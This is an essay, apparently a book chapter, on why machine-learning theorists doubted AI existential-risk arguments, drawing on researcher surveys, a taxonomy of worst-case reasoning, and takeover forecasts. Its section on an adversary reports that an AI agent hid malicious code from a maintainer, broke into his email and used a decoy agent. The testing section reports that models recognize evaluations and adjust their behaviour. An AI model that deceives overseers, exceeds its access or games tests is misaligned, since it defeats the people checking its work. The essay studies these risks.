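AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine learning researchers in the summer of 2022. Grace (2022) reports that the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median was also 5% in 2016. Respondents disagreed widely, with 48% giving a chance of at least 10% and 25% giving zero. These answers make it hard to call the field simply dismissive of the idea that AI poses an existential risk.

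*Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* tried to divide the AI Impacts respondents by research field, but the division is too rough to support conclusions about theorists, because one person labelled the specialities very quickly and only the first label counted. A firmer finding is that people who had thought more about human-level AI were more concerned about it, though this doesn't show whether the thinking led to the concern or the reverse.

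Severin Field later surveyed 111 people, about 10% of those he emailed, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most respondents were academics, and most of the people he emailed had published at NeurIPS. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off. People in the other see future AI as an agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

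| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% |
| General AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
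| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% |

Field grouped people by job, not by mathematical speciality. His closest test of the premise was a question about Markov random fields, a fairly advanced tool for describing the dependencies among many uncertain quantities. People who knew more about them were somewhat more likely to say that general AI is too far away to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). This is weak evidence for the stereotype of the sceptical theorist, because Field calculated a great many correlations and Markov random fields have little to do with adversaries.

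Many researchers resisted worst-case arguments about AI, and some of them knew a lot of worst-case mathematics, but no survey shows that this knowledge affected their response. It is more useful to compare the kinds of pessimism that safety researchers asked for with the kind that worst-case theorists already use.

### Several different reasons to assume the worst

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, wrote *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* in 2021 because he thought he and his colleagues had been mixing up different reasons for pessimism. He suggested that each reason calls for a different reply to someone who says a danger is far-fetched.

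| Reason to assume the worst | Reply to "that's far-fetched" |
|---|---|
| Something is optimizing against you | It would be a strange action, but a powerful search is looking for actions like it |
| Most of the possibilities are bad | It isn't far-fetched, so let's argue about how common such cases are |
| You want a general solution | It may be unlikely, but a solution to the hard version should also cover easier ones |
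| Your work matters most if things are worse than you expect | I agree that it's unlikely, but that is where I can make the most difference |
| Many unlikely things could each go wrong | This one probably won't happen, but it's worth ruling out along with the others |

He also mentions a point by Ryan Greenblatt, that people's plans tend to be too optimistic in general.

A worst-case theorist should immediately accept the structure of the argument from optimization, because it is minimax. Suppose ten clever people check the plans of a misaligned AI system for hidden tricks. If the system is better at finding tricks than they are at spotting them, it doesn't matter that only one plan in a billion contains a trick that would get past them. Shlegeris, like Yudkowsky, rejects the reply that things will probably be fine because so few possible actions are disastrous.

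But the argument assumes that the system is trying to get a harmful plan past its checkers. People can use minimax to decide how to act against an adversary, but no theorem shows that they face one. According to Shlegeris, a sceptic can either deny that anything is selecting for bad actions, or show that bad actions don't exist or are too hard for the system to find. Someone who believes in worst-case mathematics could reasonably give either answer.

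The argument from generality should be the most familiar to theorists. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message. They assumed this, though they didn't think anyone was really reading everyone's messages, because a method that works under that assumption also works in milder conditions, and because a failure would have taught them that people need some other protection. Alignment researchers sometimes assume for the same reason that they will have no tools for looking inside a model, even though they expect to have some. A theorist can adopt this attitude without believing that disaster is likely. The assumptions only have to be mild enough that the problem remains possible to solve, which it doesn't when an uncertainty set has no limits.

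The claim that most possibilities are bad is about a distribution, though it sounds like a worst-case claim, and a theorist has no special reason to accept it. Belrose and Pope's objection to counting arguments applies here. Shlegeris says he noticed his mistake on this point shortly before writing. A misaligned system would work against its overseers, so blocking only some of its strategies achieves little. But the training method isn't working against anybody. If half of the systems that training might produce are safe, the developer has a 50% chance of getting a safe one, and any change to training that makes the bad ones rarer is progress.

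Training determines which system we get, and that system then chooses its actions. Only the system might be an adversary. People will overestimate the danger if they treat training as hostile too, and underestimate it if they treat a misaligned system's actions as random draws.

The argument about where work matters most is ordinary calculation with probabilities. Suppose that the chance of a good outcome is

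p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − d)))

where a is the amount of progress on alignment and d is how hard the problem turns out to be. A little more progress raises p at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. The same work therefore does about 25 times as much good if the outcome is in the balance. Someone who thinks that a catastrophe is unlikely should then concentrate on situations that are worse than expected. By the same formula, someone who thinks that it is almost certain should concentrate on situations that are better than expected, so this isn't a general argument for pessimism.

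The arithmetic behind the argument from many small dangers is also sound. If each of 100 independent ways to fail has a 0.5% chance of happening, the chance that at least one happens is about 39%. Theorists often add up small probabilities like this in proofs, but in the argument about AI, someone has to estimate the 0.5%.

Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, proposed separating the question of when people should believe that things will go badly from the question of when they should concentrate on the cases where things do go badly. Theorists' training prepares them well for the second question but hardly for the first, which may account for much of the disagreement. If a safety researcher makes an assumption to get a general solution, a listener who mistakes it for a forecast will reasonably find it exaggerated.

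### Was there an adversary at all?

Many of the objections Gates heard were about whether anything would go wrong, and few were about how to reason if it did. The most common replies to the instrumental argument were that designers wouldn't choose a loss function that creates such incentives, and that people or other AI systems would supervise the system. Common replies to the alignment argument were that researchers would solve the problem in the normal course of development, that people have alignment problems too, that designers would choose the objective well, that testing would catch faults, and that alignment needn't be perfect.

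Most of these replies deny that there is an adversary, which makes sense from people who learned their worst-case mathematics from theories that place the adversary outside the system. In those theories, nature sets the losses, an attacker poisons the data, or a stranger reads the published statistics, while the algorithm does exactly what its designer wrote. In the safety argument, the algorithm itself may be the adversary, but someone who thinks of AI as a tool has no reason to suspect it. We can't tell from the surveys how often this explains the replies, but it is consistent with Field's survey, in which 37% of respondents expected future AI to have no goals of its own.

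As a justification, it depends on a prediction about what developers would build, and that prediction looks less plausible now than it did in 2022. In a November 2026 lecture, Paul Christiano described a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Shivaune Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that a Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. It then hid this from the human maintainer, broke into the maintainer's email, and set up a second agent that posed as a user to make the request look reasonable. The case shows that a system may treat the person checking its work as an obstacle even though no one designed it to. It doesn't show that AI systems develop aims of their own, because people had given the agent its task.

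### Would testing have caught the faults?

The reply about testing is natural in a field that ranks its programs by test scores. Testing works well for common faults, but not for rare ones or for systems that recognize tests. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes Christiano as saying that AI systems "can become aware that they are being tested". Christiano added that they already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants.

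The GitHub case supports both sides, because the agent misbehaved during a safety evaluation and people found out. Testing catches serious faults, including some deceptive ones, but it can't show how many similar cases went unnoticed, and a more capable agent would presumably be better at hiding its misbehavior. In early 2022, researchers who trusted testing had much less reason to worry about this, since the systems of the time showed little sign of distinguishing tests from ordinary use.

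### A problem without a definition

Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for her work in cryptography, explained in a talk for OpenAI's forum that cryptographers build the adversary into the definition of a problem. If nobody might be listening, for example, two people can send their messages unencrypted. By late 2025 she was applying the same approach to AI. The abstract of her talk in MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Forum with Shafi Goldwasser* (2025) describes how cryptography made it possible to trust platforms controlled by "worst case adversaries".

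Alignment was the exception. Goldwasser was at first interested in using cryptographic tools for it, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025). But when she looked up the term, she found that it meant aligning AI with human values. She said she didn't know what that meant, since "human values seem to be a moving target".

A worst-case theorist's most likely objection is that AI safety lacks a clearly defined problem, and this objection doesn't depend on optimism about AI. Robust optimization needs a specified uncertainty set, and differential privacy spread partly because it had a precise definition. Gates's interviews suggest that the lack of a clear problem also deterred other researchers. Of the 55 people who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, and nearly all of those 13 said they would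 need to learn more or have a more specific research question or better incentives.

The objection is a good reason to doubt any claimed proof that a system is aligned. But a danger can be real before anyone has defined it, as with the fragile plans in robust optimization.

### How much did remoteness and careers matter?

In the AI Impacts survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2059, which was then 37 years away. In Gates's interviews, people who thought such systems would never exist were more likely to reject the arguments. Among people who gave a date, though, those who expected general AI in 50 to 200 years were less likely to accept the alignment argument than both those who expected it sooner and those who expected it later.

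Remoteness had a clearer connection with what people wanted to do. Of those who thought that general AI would come, 22% were interested in alignment research or already doing it, compared with none of those who thought it never would. Interest also fell as the expected date moved further away. (Gates tended not to ask this question of people who had rejected the arguments, to avoid annoying them, so the exact figures mean little.)

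Accepting the alignment argument made surprisingly little difference to whether people wanted to work on alignment. Of the 50 people who answered both questions, 32% of those who called the argument valid were already working on alignment or interested in doing so, compared with 31% of those who didn't. People who weren't interested in working on it said that they had other priorities and skills, that it wasn't their problem, or that they would want to see examples in current systems first. These responses are the best available evidence that professional incentives mattered. In 2022, an academic working on benchmarks or theorems could publish a paper within the year, but it wasn't clear what a paper on controlling superintelligence should contain.

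There is less evidence that disappointment with worst-case theory made people sceptical. This is plausible, since a generation of researchers had learned from vacuous bounds to trust test scores over pessimistic theorems. Belrose and Pope later made this kind of argument explicitly. But it isn't among the common objections that Gates recorded, and it would apply more to people who had watched the theory fail than to those still proving theorems.

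### Engineers, philosophers and unfamiliar messengers

Jacob Steinhardt, who helped revive robust statistics, thought people were also divided by their style of reasoning. In a passage that Field quotes, he describes an engineering approach and a philosophy approach. The engineering approach starts from problems found in current or past systems, including small ones that might get worse. People who take the philosophy approach focus more on what happens once systems become extremely capable, and they accept thought experiments that are implausible with current technology and abstractions that leave out many details.

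Worst-case theorists reason about limits and imaginary opponents, which gave them something in common with the philosophers. But a theorem needs exact definitions from the start, and the philosophical arguments often began with a story about a future machine and left the definitions for later. Theorists therefore had cause to be unhappy with both the philosophers, who had not stated a precise problem, and the engineers, who had no guarantees.

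Steinhardt wrote in early 2022 that he had started out mostly on the engineering side and had come to believe that machine learning researchers greatly underrated the philosophical side. His reason was empirical. Larger models had repeatedly gained abilities that nobody had expected from smaller ones, so the field's history was a reason not to assume that future systems would have the same problems as current ones.

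Who made the arguments may also have mattered. Many of the best-known arguments came from people outside academic machine learning, such as Yudkowsky, and Gates found that researchers preferred technical material by other machine learning researchers. Field tested this by giving people one of four texts at random. They rated a passage by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, most favourably. One respondent criticised another text by comparing its reasoning to Ray Kurzweil's predictions from computer hardware. But none of the texts changed people's opinions by a statistically significant amount.

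Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. He asked respondents about instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. People who knew the term were less likely to think the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in opinion. Scepticism may also cause unfamiliarity, since someone who already finds the risks silly has little reason to learn the vocabulary.

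Conversation seems to have had more effect than reading. Five or six months after Gates's interviews, 42 of the 82 people who answered a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it led them to do something new at work. These effects are self-reported, and the question didn't cover which way people's beliefs had moved. Those who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect, so many of them don't seem to have had a settled objection.

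### Theorists who took the danger seriously

Several people who knew this mathematics well never resisted worst-case arguments about AI, and others moved towards them. Christiano is the clearest example of someone who didn't resist. He trained in learning theory, tried to extend regret bounds to catastrophes, and was already working on advanced AI when most of his colleagues thought it was far off.

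His estimates have become more alarming. In November 2026 he said in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that by this he meant AI systems would pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

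In an interview that month, Christiano also gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if there is no slowdown. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The one-in-three and 10% figures are compatible, because a system able to take over might not do so.

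These are one expert's judgments, not mathematical results. Christiano is worth taking seriously because he has worked on both the theory and the practice of alignment for longer than almost anyone. But people who choose that career tend to be worried about AI before they start. His warning is therefore better evidence that someone fluent in worst-case mathematics can be alarmed about AI than that the alarm is correct.

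Scott Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing and computational complexity, took leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, he describes the worst-case fear that ideas which only work empirically will stop working "when it counts", against a superintelligence. He admits that after a few years he still has no systematic answer to what theorists can do about it. Instead he has a list of separate problems where theory has helped or might help. The best known is how to put a hidden statistical mark on text from language models. So a theorist can accept the worry completely and still find that theory offers little help with it.

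Boaz Barak, a Harvard theorist who has worked on cryptography and complexity, is harder to classify. In 2022 he and Ben Edelman argued that AI would change the world but would not take it over through superior long-term planning. In 2024 he began working on safety at OpenAI, so he evidently didn't need to accept the takeover argument to think safety was worth working on.

Aleksander Madry, who popularized adversarial training, became head of OpenAI's team on catastrophic risks in 2023, but moved to other work there the next year. Zico Kolter, who helped show the limits of uniform convergence, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and led its safety committee. Both had received AI safety grants several years earlier. Taking these jobs shows that they considered the risks worth managing, but it doesn't show how likely they thought the risks were, either then or earlier.

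Shalev-Shwartz may have moved further. In 2020 he and his co-authors had asked why practitioners weren't scared. Field cites a 2024 article in *Science* on managing extreme AI risks whose authors include Shalev-Shwartz, Hinton and Bengio. Its other authors include Dawn Song, who had worked on adversarial robustness, and Andrew Yao, whose best-known principle applies minimax reasoning to algorithms. (He isn't the Yao who wrote *The Alignment Trap*.) We can't tell from the article what each of its 25 authors believes, but people who thought the existential framing was nonsense would probably not have signed it.

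Others remain unpersuaded. Field reports that Yann LeCun puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at effectively zero, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Both men know far more about AI than most people, so technical knowledge clearly doesn't settle the question. In Field's survey, published almost three years after Gates's interviews, 43% of respondents still thought people generally overstated the catastrophic risks.

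### Good reasons to work on something else

Many of the reasons for resistance were about what to work on. In 2022 a theorist could reasonably say that alignment had no agreed definition, that journals and hiring committees wouldn't reward work on it, and that other people were better placed to do it. These reasons help explain why so few researchers joined in, but they aren't evidence about whether advanced AI is dangerous, and it was a mistake to treat them as grounds for thinking the danger was small.

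The median answer to the AI Impacts survey, a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, shows how much the two questions differed. That risk is enormous by the standards of aviation or medicine. A researcher who gave that answer and went back to proving regret bounds had not rejected the worst-case argument. Perhaps they saw nothing useful to do about the risk, or assumed that somebody else was dealing with it, which Gates found to be a common belief.

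The other reasons were claims about the danger itself, and some have held up better than others. The field's researchers forecast that general AI was decades away, so this was reasonable to believe in 2022, but progress since then has made it a poor basis for planning. There are now counterexamples to the claim that systems would have no reason to work around their supervisors, though so far they are mostly on a small scale. The claim that testing would catch faults is still partly true. Goldwasser's complaint about definitions has held up best, and it applies as much to developers who say that their systems are safe as to critics who say that they aren't.
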